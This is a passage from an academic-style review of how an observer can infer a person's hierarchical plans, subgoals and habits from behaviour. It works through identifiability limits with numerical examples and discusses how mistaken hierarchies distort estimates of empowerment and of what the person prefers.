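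In a larger study, *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) found that a preference for short programs does not fully explain people's choices. They analyzed programs that 171 people wrote for ten puzzles, where shorter programs earned higher pay. In one puzzle, two programs both had 13 instructions, but the more popular one used its routine three times, while the other used its routine twice and needed fewer actions. In another puzzle, people preferred a program that was longer than necessary but reused one short routine more often.

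To explain this, Correa and colleagues apply the restaurant prior to the calls in a program, so the routines a person has used most often are the most likely to be used again. In all ten puzzles, this model predicted people's programs better than program length or number of actions did. The researchers had first tidied about half of the programs, partly by using each routine wherever it would fit. This could favor a model of reuse, but the result also held without the tidying.

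The results of the two Lightbot studies differ slightly on what people try to keep short. In the later study, the number of actions alone predicted people's programs better than program length alone. The earlier study used puzzles chosen to make these two measures conflict, which may explain the difference.

Lightbot gives the clearest view of how people group actions, but the grouping is deliberate, since the game encourages players to use routines by giving them a button for it. The players never carried out the actions themselves, and they could revise a program before submitting it, so the final version does not show whether they thought of the routine first or found a path and shortened it afterward. The game also shows a kind of option that theories about subgoals leave out. "Walk three squares and switch on the light" works from many starting points and has no particular place as its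 target. An observer whose prior allows only options that lead to a location would fail to infer this routine.

### Pauses

A person who plans one piece at a time should pause between pieces. In studies of key pressing, people practice a fixed sequence until they can type it quickly. Correa and colleagues note that researchers then treat slow responses or errors as signs of boundaries between chunks. A typist who has learned eight keys as two groups of four would hesitate before the fifth. Researchers can use such pauses to infer a grouping without asking the person, even when the order of the keys is fixed and the person's choices therefore provide no evidence of it.

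A pause can also occur for reasons unrelated to how the person groups actions. The fifth key may be hard to reach from the fourth, or the typist may have been distracted, so researchers need many repetitions to see a stable pattern. The sequence also has to be well practiced, which makes the method better suited to studying habits than new plans. Even when a pause does mark the start of a group, it doesn't show whether the typist uses that group elsewhere, as she would if the group were an option.

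In the navigation study with 806 people, participants following a shortest route also responded more slowly at the places they later named as subgoals and at the places the theories predicted. This suggests that they paused there to plan the next part. However, Correa and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis or designed the experiment to measure response times. Places on many short routes tend to have more connections, so people may have been slower there partly because they had more options. A missing pause would also be weak evidence against a subgoal, because someone can plan a whole trip through several subgoals before taking the first step. The theory of planning costs predicts which subgoals people use but not when they plan.

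### What people inspect while planning

Researchers can also observe planning by hiding the information a person needs and recording what the person uncovers. In a 2022 experiment by Ho and colleagues, people planned a route through a maze whose walls stayed invisible until they moved the mouse over them. The mouse movements showed which walls each person considered before taking a step.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* to test how people decide what to include in a plan. In their model, a person imagines following a simple route to the goal. When the imagined route runs into a wall, she adds the wall to her mental picture and plans again from there. She leaves out walls she never runs into, even if they block an otherwise better route. The rival model assumes that people choose the set of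 walls that best balances the quality of the plan against the effort of keeping those walls in mind.

In two versions of the experiment, the step-by-step model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each wall, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the rival model. When people instead saw the whole maze and had to remember the walls afterward, the two models' correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93. Recording what people inspect can therefore help researchers tell theories apart when a memory test can't.

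The method is less direct for inferring a hierarchy because it shows what a person looked at but not how she grouped her actions. She might inspect the walls around a gap because the gap is her subgoal, or because she is checking a route one square at a time. Having to uncover walls may also change how people plan, since uncovering a wall takes more effort than glancing at it.

### Hierarchies that change

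The inference described so far assumes that one hierarchy H underlies all of a person's trips. If people build their picture of a task as they plan, as Chen and colleagues propose, that picture depends on which route they happen to imagine first, so the same person could represent the same maze differently on two attempts. The study was about walls, not subgoals, but Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar process might help explain how people choose subgoals. They also expect people to rely more on ready-made landmarks in familiar places such as their hometown. Assuming a fixed hierarchy is therefore safer for a daily walk to the station than for a first visit to a city.

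People also change how much detail they use. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), 70 people worked out how the contents of some flasks affected one another. At every step they chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. From the first of four tasks to the last, the share of medium choices rose from 35 to 46 percent and the share of coarse choices fell from 25 to 17 percent. People who chose medium detail more often also tended to reach more of their goals, though the correlation was modest (0.24).

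Dai and colleagues measured the detail of observations, not the grouping of actions, so their result applies to hierarchies only by analogy. But if people adjust one part of their representation during a single session, an observer should not assume that the rest stays fixed. Tomov and colleagues' model predicts such changes, because every new trip is evidence about which places belong together. Li and McClelland's networks suggest another kind of change, since their preference for well-connected places was strongest early in training and then weakened. The researchers predict the same for people as they get to know a place.

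An observer can detect a single, lasting change in a hierarchy. Suppose the woman goes by way of her office for ten mornings and then walks the direct route for ten. An observer who assumes a fixed hierarchy has to treat the two routes as equally attractive, which gives this exact record a probability of about one in a million. If she instead had a habit in each period that she followed 95 percent of the time, the probability is about 0.36. The change could have come on any of the 20 mornings, so the observer divides 0.36 by 20, and the record is still about 19,000 times more probable with a change than without one.

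A hierarchy is much harder to detect if she rebuilds it every morning. If the office comes to mind as a subgoal on a random half of her mornings, her record will look just like that of someone who always has both routes in mind and finds them equally good. That person could choose either route on any morning, but she can't choose the direct route when only the office comes to mind.

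## How much behavior does it take to tell one hierarchy from another?

Sometimes an observer can't tell which hierarchy a person uses because there is too little behavior to go on. In other cases two hierarchies predict exactly the same behavior, and more of it doesn't help. One quantity covers both problems. Suppose the person uses hierarchy H₁ and the observer is comparing it with H₂. The average evidence per trip is

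K = Σ P(path | H₁) × ln [P(path | H₁) / P(path | H₂)]

summed over every path she might take. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. If the observer starts with even odds, the evidence for H₁ typically reaches 20 to 1 after about (ln 20) / K trips, or roughly 3 / K. If K is zero, the odds never move.

### A walk across a small grid

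Suppose a woman's destination is two blocks to the right and two blocks up, and she makes no mistakes. Six shortest routes lead there, and four of them pass the center of the grid. If she always aims for the center first, she takes each of those four with probability 1/4. A flat walker who picks one of the six routes at random takes each with probability 1/6. A trip past the center is 1.5 times as likely if she aims for it. Seven such trips give odds of 17 to 1 in favor of her aiming for the center, and eight give 26 to 1.

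The number of trips needed changes if the flat walker breaks ties differently. In the softmax model of Nakahashi and colleagues, the walker chooses afresh at every corner. If she goes right twice, she must then go up twice. Each of the two routes along the edge therefore has a probability of 1/4, and each of the four routes through the center has a probability of 1/8. Each trip through the center now favors the subgoal by two to one, so five trips are enough.

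Both figures assume that she aims for the center every time. If she does so only on some trips and otherwise walks like a flat walker, an observer needs far more of them:

| How often she aims for the center | Trips for odds of 20 to 1, flat walker picks whole routes | Trips for odds of 20 to 1, flat walker picks at each corner |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 8 | 5 |
| Half the time | 43 | 23 |
| One trip in four | about 180 | about 95 |
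| One trip in ten | about 1,180 | about 600 |

Halving the frequency roughly quadruples the number of trips needed. For someone who makes the walk 250 times a year, the largest figure in the table is nearly five years of behavior. The figures are also averages. If the person uses the subgoal half the time, only slightly more than half of all 43-trip records reach 20 to 1. The observer needs about 110 trips for a 90 percent chance of reaching that ratio.

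The number of trips needed also depends on the prior. An observer who starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the center, perhaps because many other places could be subgoals, needs 14 trips instead of 8 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor.

Longer walks are more informative. If the destination is ten blocks right and ten up, only 34 percent of the shortest routes pass the center, so passing it is less likely to be a coincidence. Three trips are then enough with either tie-breaking rule.

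### Bottlenecks

The evidence disappears completely if the suspected subgoal is a bottleneck. Let b be a bridge that every route to the station g must cross. Each step costs c, there is no discounting, and d counts the steps between two places. Suppose the woman is at a corner s before the bridge and action a would take her to s′. If she is aiming for the bridge, with a reward R_b for reaching it, the value of that action is

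Q_b(s, a) = R_b − c × [1 + d(s′, b)]

If she is aiming for the station, with a reward R_g, she still has to cross the bridge, so the distance splits into two parts:

Q_g(s, a) = R_g − c × [1 + d(s′, b) + d(b, g)]

The difference between the two is R_g − R_b − c × d(b, g). This is the same number for every action at s, because the action does not appear in it. Call it C. The softmax probability for someone aiming at the station is then

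exp(β(Q_b + C)) / Σ exp(β(Q_b + C)) = exp(βQ_b) / Σ exp(βQ_b)

because the factor exp(βC) appears above and below the line and cancels. Before the bridge, the two walkers turn each way with identical probabilities. After the bridge, both are aiming for the station. Every path therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and the ratio stays at 1 after any number of trips.

The proof holds even if streets differ in cost, as long as the total cost is the cost up to the bridge plus the cost after it. It also holds if she allows for her own future slips, since her expected costs add up in the same way. With three bottlenecks in a row, each may or may not be a subgoal, and all eight combinations tie.

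Discounting would break the tie, but it wouldn't help much. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, steps cost nothing, and the place she is aiming for is worth 10. One step from the bridge, she can step forward or back. She steps forward 87 percent of the time if she is aiming for the bridge, but 75 percent if she is aiming for a station five steps beyond it, because with discounting, a delay loses less value when the reward is farther away. An observer who doesn't know her β can explain the extra backward steps just as well by a lower β.

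This result is awkward because the theories in the previous section predict that people will choose bottlenecks as subgoals. In the six-place town, M saves the most planning, but every trip from A or B to the other side goes through M whether or not the traveler aims for it. An observer who starts out 90 percent sure that M is a subgoal will still be 90 percent sure after a thousand trips, and that confidence comes entirely from the theory. More generally, a good subgoal rarely causes a detour, so people who choose their subgoals well leave less evidence of them.

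### Stopping and choosing again

Different rules for moving from one option to the next can also produce the same behavior. In Zhang and Paschalidis's model, stopping an option and selecting it again looks the same as never stopping. With two options, the observer cannot distinguish the rule for stopping from the rule for selecting the next option at a given state, even if the woman announces at every step which option she is running.

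Suppose her options are "go to the office" and "go to the station". At some corner, two different accounts of her give the same switching rates:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the office" stops | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Go to the station" stops | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After a stop, she selects the office | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After a stop, she selects the station | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| She switches from office to station | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
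| She switches from station to office | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The observer has to estimate three unknown numbers (two stopping rates and one selection probability) from only two switching rates. Any probability of selecting the office between 0.3 and 0.8 fits equally well if the stopping rates change to match, so the observer can't tell which option she prefers. Expectation-maximization doesn't help, because the values it finds depend on the first guess.

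Adding a third option, "go to the shop", can remove the tie. If she switches from the office option to the station 15 percent of the time and to the shop 10 percent, she must select the station 1.5 times as often as the shop. This is because both switches require the office option to stop first, so their ratio depends only on how she selects the next option. If she switches from the station option to the office 25 percent of the time and to the shop 10 percent, she must likewise select the office 2.5 times as often as the shop. The selection probabilities are then 0.5 for the office, 0.3 for the station and 0.2 for the shop. The office option stops with probability 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, and the other stopping probabilities can be calculated the same way.

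Three options give six switching rates for five unknowns, so one rate is left over to check the model. The check can fail if, for example, she tends to go to the shop specifically after the office, because in the model her selection depends only on where she is.

The tie also disappears if the observer assumes that some probabilities are the same in different states. Zhang and Paschalidis do this in their row of four places, where an option stops with one probability at the end it leads to and with one minus that probability everywhere else. Ignoring the small failure chance in their example, the agent switches from the left option to the right one 32 percent of the time at the left end and 8 percent of the time one place further in. The two stopping rates add up to 1, so the two switching rates add up to the probability of selecting the right option, 0.40. Dividing 0.32 by 0.40 gives a stopping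 rate of 0.8 at the left end. If a real person's stopping rates do not add up to 1, the same arithmetic produces definite numbers that are wrong.

Observing the stops directly would settle the question without such an assumption. A pause might reveal a stop even when she continues with the same option, though people also pause for other reasons.

### Limited foresight

So far the only alternative considered has been a flat walker who plans perfectly. Real people differ from that walker in several ways that can look like a hierarchy.

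A person with limited foresight also plans her route in segments, but the points where she plans again should move with her starting point, whereas a regular subgoal should stay where it is. This assumes that she always looks equally far ahead, which Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt. In their two road tasks, a model that let foresight change from moment to moment predicted people's actions better than a version that kept it fixed within each episode, by three percentage points in one task and four in the other. When a vehicle was near, the fitted model relied more on short-sighted planning in the crossing task and more on far-sighted planning on the highway. If a busy crossing always shortens someone's foresight, she will plan again there wherever she started, and the crossing will look like a subgoal. The observer would then have to vary the traffic as well, because she should still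 plan again at the crossing when it is quiet, such as at six in the morning, only if it is a subgoal.

The inferred foresight is uncertain. On the highway, the estimated change in foresight near a vehicle was barely reproducible across training runs. Kim and colleagues also point out that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning produce the same behavior.

The extreme possibility is that the person does not look ahead at all. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) applied a model built for robots to the Tower of London, a clinical test in which people rearrange three colored beads on three pegs to match a target. At each step, the model computes which immediate change would do most to bring the beads closer to the target. If one bead blocks another, moving the blocking bead can become the best available change. To an observer, this looks like setting a subgoal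 and then pursuing it, but the model has no stored subgoals and does not simulate future positions.

Migacev and colleagues ranked 24 problems by how difficult they were for the reactive model and compared that ranking with those for four groups of people. Breadth-first search, which explores all possible moves in order of distance, matched 155 healthy people at least as well as the reactive model did. The reactive model was reliably closer for 51 people with Parkinson's disease and 60 who had had a stroke. It was also closer for 29 people with mild cognitive impairment, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

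The result for healthy people is probably less favorable to the reactive model than it appears. Earlier work that Migacev and colleagues cite found that breadth-first search describes healthy people poorly and that planners with an adjustable depth describe them much better. The study also compared difficulty across whole groups, which is weak evidence of how any one person reached a solution. Still, a series of sensible intermediate steps is not enough to show that someone planned them. The most useful problems for an observer are ones where the most obvious next step interferes with a later one, because a reactive solver takes that step anyway, while someone who has planned both steps can avoid it.

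### Habit

A habit can also produce the same detour every morning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action may come from a goal, a habit or both. Experimenters usually test for habit by changing what the outcome is worth. If the woman's train starts leaving from a different station and she still sets off past her office, habit becomes a better explanation than planning.

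On the small grid, an observer who ignores habit can be badly wrong. Suppose she takes exactly the same route through the center on all eight trips. The earlier calculation gives odds of 26 to 1 that she aims for the center. But she would then have four equally good routes, so the chance of this exact record is (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. If she instead had a fixed routine, which could have been any of the six routes, the chance would be 1/6. The record is therefore about 11,000 times as likely under a fixed routine as under the subgoal. If her eight trips had been spread over all four central routes, a fixed routine could not have explained them.

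In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) put habits and goals in direct competition. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press one of four keys whenever a target lit up. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve, which participants were not told about. Occasionally two targets lit up at once. One was rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and participants knew which positions were more likely to be rewarded. The next key in the practiced sequence was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

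In a simplified version of their model, the probability of choosing the better key is

1 / (1 + exp(−(goal + habit)))

where "goal" is how strongly the person prefers the better key and "habit" is how strongly practice favors it. The habit term is negative if practice favors the other key. Three quite different people then look the same whenever habit and goal agree:

| Strength of goal | Strength of habit | Better key when they agree | Better key when they conflict |
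|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% |

Only conflicts distinguish one hierarchy from another. Each participant completed 6,720 trials over two days, but only about 250 were conflicts. A person's ordinary day probably contains even fewer conflicts, since most habits form because they serve some goal.

Compared with blocks that had no sequence, participants chose the better key more often when it continued the sequence and less often when it didn't. Models that counted how often a person had performed each short run of keys fit the choices better than models without such a count. For half of the participants, there was also substantial evidence that the habit's influence changed when the habit conflicted with the goal. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as people holding the habit back. If they are right, the trials that best reveal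 a habit may also make it look weaker than it is on other trials.

A practiced run of actions can itself be an option, so habit is not always a rival to hierarchy. *Habits of Mind* (Éltető and Dayan, 2023) presents a planner that uses its own habits to search through possible sequences of moves. It favors moves that have often followed the preceding ones, and joins moves into a chunk when one predictably follows another. The planner solved puzzles in which blocks had to fill a silhouette, and it reused its chunks on new silhouettes even though no exact situation ever recurred. When it had little time to search, it did better than an ordinary planner on puzzles that suited the chunks.

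Éltető and Dayan then gave the model puzzles that allowed the familiar blocks in several orders, and it preferred solutions that kept the practiced order. This simulation suggests a test for people. If several orders work equally well and someone keeps using the old one, that is evidence that the person groups those actions, even if the observer doesn't know of any subgoal.

### A person who is still learning

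Someone new to a city may go past her office because she has not yet found the direct route. Most methods for inferring rewards assume she has already settled into her way of choosing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer while she is still learning.

The first case is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. In general, an observer of such a person can learn only which action is best. The proof uses someone who always takes the first action. She has no regret whether only that action is rewarding or all actions are equally rewarding. Whatever the observer guesses, the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices in at least one of these two cases.

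Their second learner makes softmax choices based on her current estimates, which approach the true values over time. This lets the observer estimate the values from how often she takes each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the learner's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks toward zero. The observer has to know β, and the bound on the observer's error gets worse if the learner takes some actions rarely.

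Her early mornings can distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose the direct route is worth 2 more than the route past the office and β is 1, so she goes direct 88 percent of the time once she knows both. For the first 20 mornings, she knows only the route past the office. After 100 mornings, she will have gone direct about 70 times, and the counting method gives a difference of 0.87. After 1,000 mornings, it gives 1.84. Ignoring the first 20 mornings would give the right answer much sooner, but the observer would have to know when she found the direct route.

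Neither of these learners has options, so the guarantee does not extend to hierarchies. An observer of hierarchies can detect learning mainly from a trend in behavior. If the person visits the office less often as she gets to know the streets, the office may never have been a regular subgoal. Or she may have had that subgoal and dropped it, and her routes would look much the same in either case.

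### Observations that separate the explanations

Because K depends on the trip, an observer who can choose which trips to watch can save a lot of time. Trips to different destinations are a good start. If the woman passes the same corner on her way to the station, the market and the pool, although each trip has equally short routes that avoid it, a liking for that corner could explain this but a fixed routine for reaching the station couldn't.

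Seeing her in the same place in different circumstances also helps. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (2024) treats different actions in the same state as the reason to look for subtasks, since a single fixed policy cannot explain them. But softmax choice also produces this variation, so the observer should check whether it depends on what she was doing before. Suppose a flat walker with a given destination would turn left at a corner half the time. If the woman, with the same destination, turns left 90 percent of the time on the way out of the park and 10 percent on the way out of the bank, eight or nine visits are enough for odds of 20 to 1 against the flat walker. At 60 and 40 percent, it takes about 150 visits.

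Even then, dependence on the past does not prove she has a hierarchy. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, a study of chimpanzee tool use, makes the general point that links between non-adjacent actions are necessary but not sufficient for hierarchical organization. The woman might turn left after the bank, for example, because she is carrying cash and prefers a busy street.

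Changes to the map can reveal a subgoal that ordinary trips cannot. If the town builds a second bridge that shortens the walk to the station by two blocks, the old bridge is no longer a bottleneck. With β = 1, a flat walker who knows about the new bridge uses the old one only 12 percent of the time. If the woman would always use the old bridge when it is her subgoal, each crossing there favors the subgoal by about eight to one, and two crossings by about 70 to one. The observer should first make sure she knows about the new bridge. Habit would also keep her on the old one for a while, even if it were not her subgoal.

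Closing a street helps to separate a subgoal from a habit. If roadworks block a walker's usual way to the office, she can't repeat her usual turns. If she is aiming for the office, she will find another way there, while a flat walker, who has no subgoal, will head for the station from wherever the roadworks leave her. If she skips the office, the evidence is weaker, because someone who chooses options for their value may also drop one that has become too long.

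An observer can learn more from each trip by looking at how the person moves. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, had 20 people point to a sequence of large targets and used the shape of their hand movements to infer how they organized the sequence. Unlike the key-pressing studies, theirs did not require long practice. If something similar holds for walking, the path someone takes across a bridge might show where she is heading next, even though everyone has to cross it.

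### Learning from several people

An observer with only a few trips per person may want to combine data from several people. Suppose that five out of six trips across the small grid pass the center, compared with four out of six for flat walkers who pick whole routes. Perhaps everyone aims for the center half the time, or perhaps half of the people always do and the others never do. With one trip per person, both possibilities predict the same record, so the observer can't tell them apart however many people are observed. With eight trips each, the predictions differ clearly, but the observer has to know who made which trip. If everyone aims for the center half the time, 23 percent of people will pass it on all eight trips, compared with 52 percent if the population is split.

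Differences between people can reveal things that no single person's behavior would. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) considers an observer who sees where people end up but not what they do. In general, the observer can't infer the actions from one person's behavior. If a person ends up in each of two places half the time, she may be choosing between two actions that always take her to the place she intends, or between two that each do so three-quarters of the time.

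With several people, the observer can use the fact that the world responds to everyone in the same way. For a person e at place s,

P(next place | s, e) = Σ P(next place | s, a) × P(a | s, e), summed over the hidden actions a

The effects of the hidden actions are the same for everyone, but the probabilities of the actions differ from person to person. Many combinations of effects and probabilities can reproduce the data. Schur's method picks the one in which the effects are as close together as possible, so that it attributes no more to the actions than the differences between people require. If people's behavior is varied enough, this recovers the true effects and each person's probabilities. It doesn't recover the names of the actions, but a few labeled examples can supply them.

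The theorem requires the observer to know the number of hidden actions and who acted each time. There must be at least as many people as actions, and the actions must have distinct effects. A person's identity must affect what happens next only through the action she takes. This last assumption is reasonable for walking a block but less so for throwing a ball, because some people throw better than others.

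The condition on variety is the hardest to meet with human data. It implies that, at every place and for every hidden action, someone never takes that action. With two actions, at every place one person must always take the first and another must always take the second. Softmax choice rules this out because it gives every action some probability. Suppose the two most different people take the first action 90 and 10 percent of the time. The method will then treat each person's mixture as a single action, so neither person's behavior will appear to vary. The error is small if people are very consistent and want different things, but consistent people who want the same thing all act alike, which removes the variety the condition requires. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a method cannot recover hidden actions because the actor always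 does the same thing in a given state.

Schur's hidden items are primitive actions, which an observer of a walk can usually see. In a hierarchy, the hidden items are options. The same equation could apply to options if the next stretch of behavior replaced the next place, but Schur does not prove a result for them. One condition might be easier to meet, since a person who has never learned the way past the office never chooses that option. Others would be harder, because the observer would have to know where each stretch begins and how many options there are, and people would have to carry out a shared option in the same way. If two colleagues walk to the office along different streets, their routes count as two options, so a town where people take their own routes could easily have more options than people.

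## How does a wrong hierarchy distort estimates of what a person can do and wants?

An observer who cannot tell which of two hierarchies a person uses may still predict her next trip well, but helping her is harder. The two hierarchies may lead to different conclusions about which places she can reach, and about whether she takes her usual route because she likes it or because she knows no other.

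### Counting what a person can do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the standard measure of what someone can do, empowerment, in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world. If every action has a certain result, the measure reduces to a count:

empowerment = log₂ (number of distinct outcomes the person can bring about)

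Someone who can bring about only one outcome has 0 bits, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds 1 bit.

Suppose a woman stands in an open grid of streets and takes exactly four steps, each one block up, down, left or right. She could take 4⁴ = 256 sequences of steps, but many end in the same place, and only 25 cells are possible endpoints. A flat planner who can use any of the sequences has log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits of choice over where to end up. If the woman knows how to get to only three of those cells, which hold her office, a shop and the station, she has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

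Outcomes count toward a person's empowerment only if they are distinct. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a robot that can open doors for a person. Her empowerment doesn't increase if the robot opens a door that is too small for her, or a second door to a place she can already reach.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) replaces primitive actions with skills, or options, so that empowerment measures how many distinct skills a person can carry out from where she is. Three skills that all lead to the same random mix of three places give 0 bits, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) illustrates, while three that each lead to a different place give 1.58 bits. The formula is the same for a flat planner and for someone with options. Only the list of things she can do changes, so any mistake in that list directly affects the result.

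### Four mistakes about the hierarchy

The simplest mistake is to miss an option. An observer who has never seen the woman go to the shop may count only two destinations, or 1 bit. The observer's estimate of what she wants is also less accurate, as it was for the flat observer of the simulated taxi driver.

Missing an option causes a larger underestimate when a person makes several choices in a row. Suppose she has four options, makes three choices, and every sequence ends differently. She can reach 4³ = 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits. An observer who misses one option counts 3³ = 27 outcomes, or 4.75 bits. The underestimate is 1.25 bits, three times that for a single choice. It is smaller if different sequences can end in the same place. On the grid, an observer who thinks the woman cannot go left counts 15 of the 25 cells she can reach in four steps, an underestimate of 0.74 bits. It would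 be 1.66 bits if every sequence of four steps ended differently.

An observer can also believe a person has an option that she lacks. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the woman also knows the way to the library, which raises the estimate of her empowerment to 2 bits. In ten trips she never goes there. Under softmax choice with β = 1, the probability of this is 6 percent if she values all four places equally, and 85 percent if she values the library 3 units less than the others. The observer would therefore favor dislike of the library over equal preference by 15 to 1, when in fact she doesn't know how to get there.

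Putting a boundary between options in the wrong place changes how they can be combined. Suppose the observer has seen the woman walk from home to the station and from the gym to the market, passing her office both times. If one option ends at the office and another begins there, she can recombine them, so from home she can reach the office, the station or the market. If the observer treats each trip as one unbroken option, she seems able to reach only the station from home, and her estimated empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 0. With five ways into the office and five ways out, a boundary at the office allows 25 trips, while unbroken options allow only five. A misplaced boundary also distorts estimates of what she wants. An observer who puts it one block short of the office will wrongly infer that she wants to reach that street corner.

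The last mistake concerns how reliably she carries out an option. Once results are uncertain, counting outcomes is no longer enough, and empowerment depends on what happens when things go wrong. Suppose each of her three options works 80 percent of the time:

| What happens the other 20 percent of the time | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| She gets lost, and ends up in the same wrong place whichever destination she chose | 1.27 bits |
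| She ends up at one of the other two destinations, each equally often | 0.66 bits |

An observer who assumes she never fails would calculate 1.58 bits in both cases. Misjudging her reliability also distorts the estimate of what she wants. In the earlier example, wrong turns on unfamiliar streets lengthened the woman's direct route from 10 blocks to 15, so she went past her office 95 percent of the time. An observer who assumes she makes no wrong turns can reproduce that figure only by adding 5 units of reward to the street by the office, as if she would walk five extra blocks just to see it.

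Another weakness of empowerment is that reliable failure scores as high as reliable success. If someone swapped the signs at every bus stop, so that each bus took her to a definite but wrong place, she would still have 1.58 bits of empowerment but would never arrive where she meant to go. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a related measure, how much a person's path reveals about her goal, has the same weakness. Exchanging the results of her actions leaves that measure unchanged, even if she can no longer attain any goal.

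### Averaging over hierarchies

An observer who is unsure of the hierarchy should not pick the likeliest one and count its outcomes. With N(H) for the number of outcomes under hierarchy H, the expected empowerment is

Σ P(H | D) × log₂ N(H), summed over every hierarchy

The observer has to assign weights to whole hierarchies, because separate probabilities for each place don't determine the expected empowerment. Suppose the observer is certain that the woman can get to the station, and gives the office, the shop and the library a probability of one half each. If these three probabilities are independent, the expected empowerment is 1.22 bits. If instead she is equally likely to be a newcomer who knows only the station or a local who knows all four places, the separate probabilities are still one half, but the expected empowerment is 1 bit.

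### When two counts rank the same help differently

Errors in the estimate matter most when they change a decision. Suppose the town can afford either a footpath or a ramp. The footpath would open up ten new cells, none of which the woman knows how to use. The ramp would open up one, the entrance to a library she knows how to reach but cannot enter.

| | Footpath | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Flat count | from 25 to 35 cells, +0.49 bits | from 25 to 26 cells, +0.06 bits |
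| Count of her own destinations | from 3 to 3, no gain | from 3 to 4, +0.42 bits |

The flat count favors the footpath by a wide margin, and the count based on the person favors the ramp by almost as much. If the observer gives probability p to the flat model and 1 − p to the three destinations, the expected gains are equal at p = 0.49, and the footpath is the better choice only when p is higher.

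That figure depends on taking logarithms before averaging. If the observer averages the number of outcomes first, the footpath adds 10p outcomes and the ramp adds 1, so the observer will choose the footpath whenever p is above 0.10. Averaging the logarithms is safer because the flat model's large numbers otherwise dominate the decision, even if the observer thinks that model is probably wrong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such reversals can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximizes empowerment may choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over things none of her goals require, and reject one that would let her attain every goal she might have. They also compared measures in randomly generated one-step environments that excluded the mechanisms behind such extreme cases. The scores were correlated, but the measures ranked the same state best only about half the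 time. Their analysis takes the list of possible goals as given, but an observer of a real person would have to infer it.

Someone also has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that an agent can gain empowerment by disturbing unimportant things it controls. In one game environment, they therefore counted only changes to what the agent was carrying and left out its health and hunger, so that it would not learn to control those for their own sake.

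### Routes that a person never takes

Suppose the town builds the footpath and the woman never uses it. She may be unable to, perhaps because of a locked gate, she may never have thought of it, or she may know about it and not want to use it. Her record looks the same in all three cases, but her available choices differ. If she can't use the path, it isn't one of her choices. If she hasn't thought of it, it isn't one yet, though a single remark from a friend could add it. If she just doesn't want to use it, it is still one of her choices, because she could take it tomorrow if her wishes changed.

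| Why she never takes the footpath | A friend tells her about it | The town removes any obstacle | Her usual route becomes much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | no change | she may start | no change |
| Unconsidered | she may start | no change | no change unless she looks for another way |
| Unwanted | no change | no change | she may start |

Economists call the alternatives that someone actually compares her consideration set. In a simple model of this kind, each alternative comes to mind with its own probability, independently of the others, and the person takes the best one that does. Suppose the woman walks the direct route on 20 percent of mornings, goes past her office on 72 percent, and takes the bus on the remaining 8 percent, when neither walk has occurred to her. Two opposite accounts of her fit these figures exactly:

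| | She prefers the direct route | She prefers the office route |
|---|---|---|
| The direct route comes to mind | 20% of mornings | 71% of mornings |
| The office route comes to mind | 90% of mornings | 72% of mornings |
| Use of the office route if the direct route closes | 90% | 72% |
| Use of the direct route if the office route closes | 20% | 71% |

An observer who watches her only on ordinary mornings can never learn which route she prefers. Closing one route for a few weeks would settle the question, provided the closure doesn't change which routes she thinks of. But it may, because a barrier and a diversion sign could prompt her to think of another route.

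Much of the work on inferring preferences assumes that people consider every option available to them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economists' models of repeated choice alongside inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard form of both, a person chooses among all the actions feasible in her situation, so a route she has never thought of is treated as one she has rejected. According to Rawat and Rust, both fields also face the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behavior.

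The standard form can still be useful. One large application estimated travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. But if travelers avoided a road mainly because they didn't know about it, the estimate would wrongly show that they disliked it. Recommendations based on that estimate would then keep steering people away from a road they might have wanted to take.

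### Mistakes about what the person chose from

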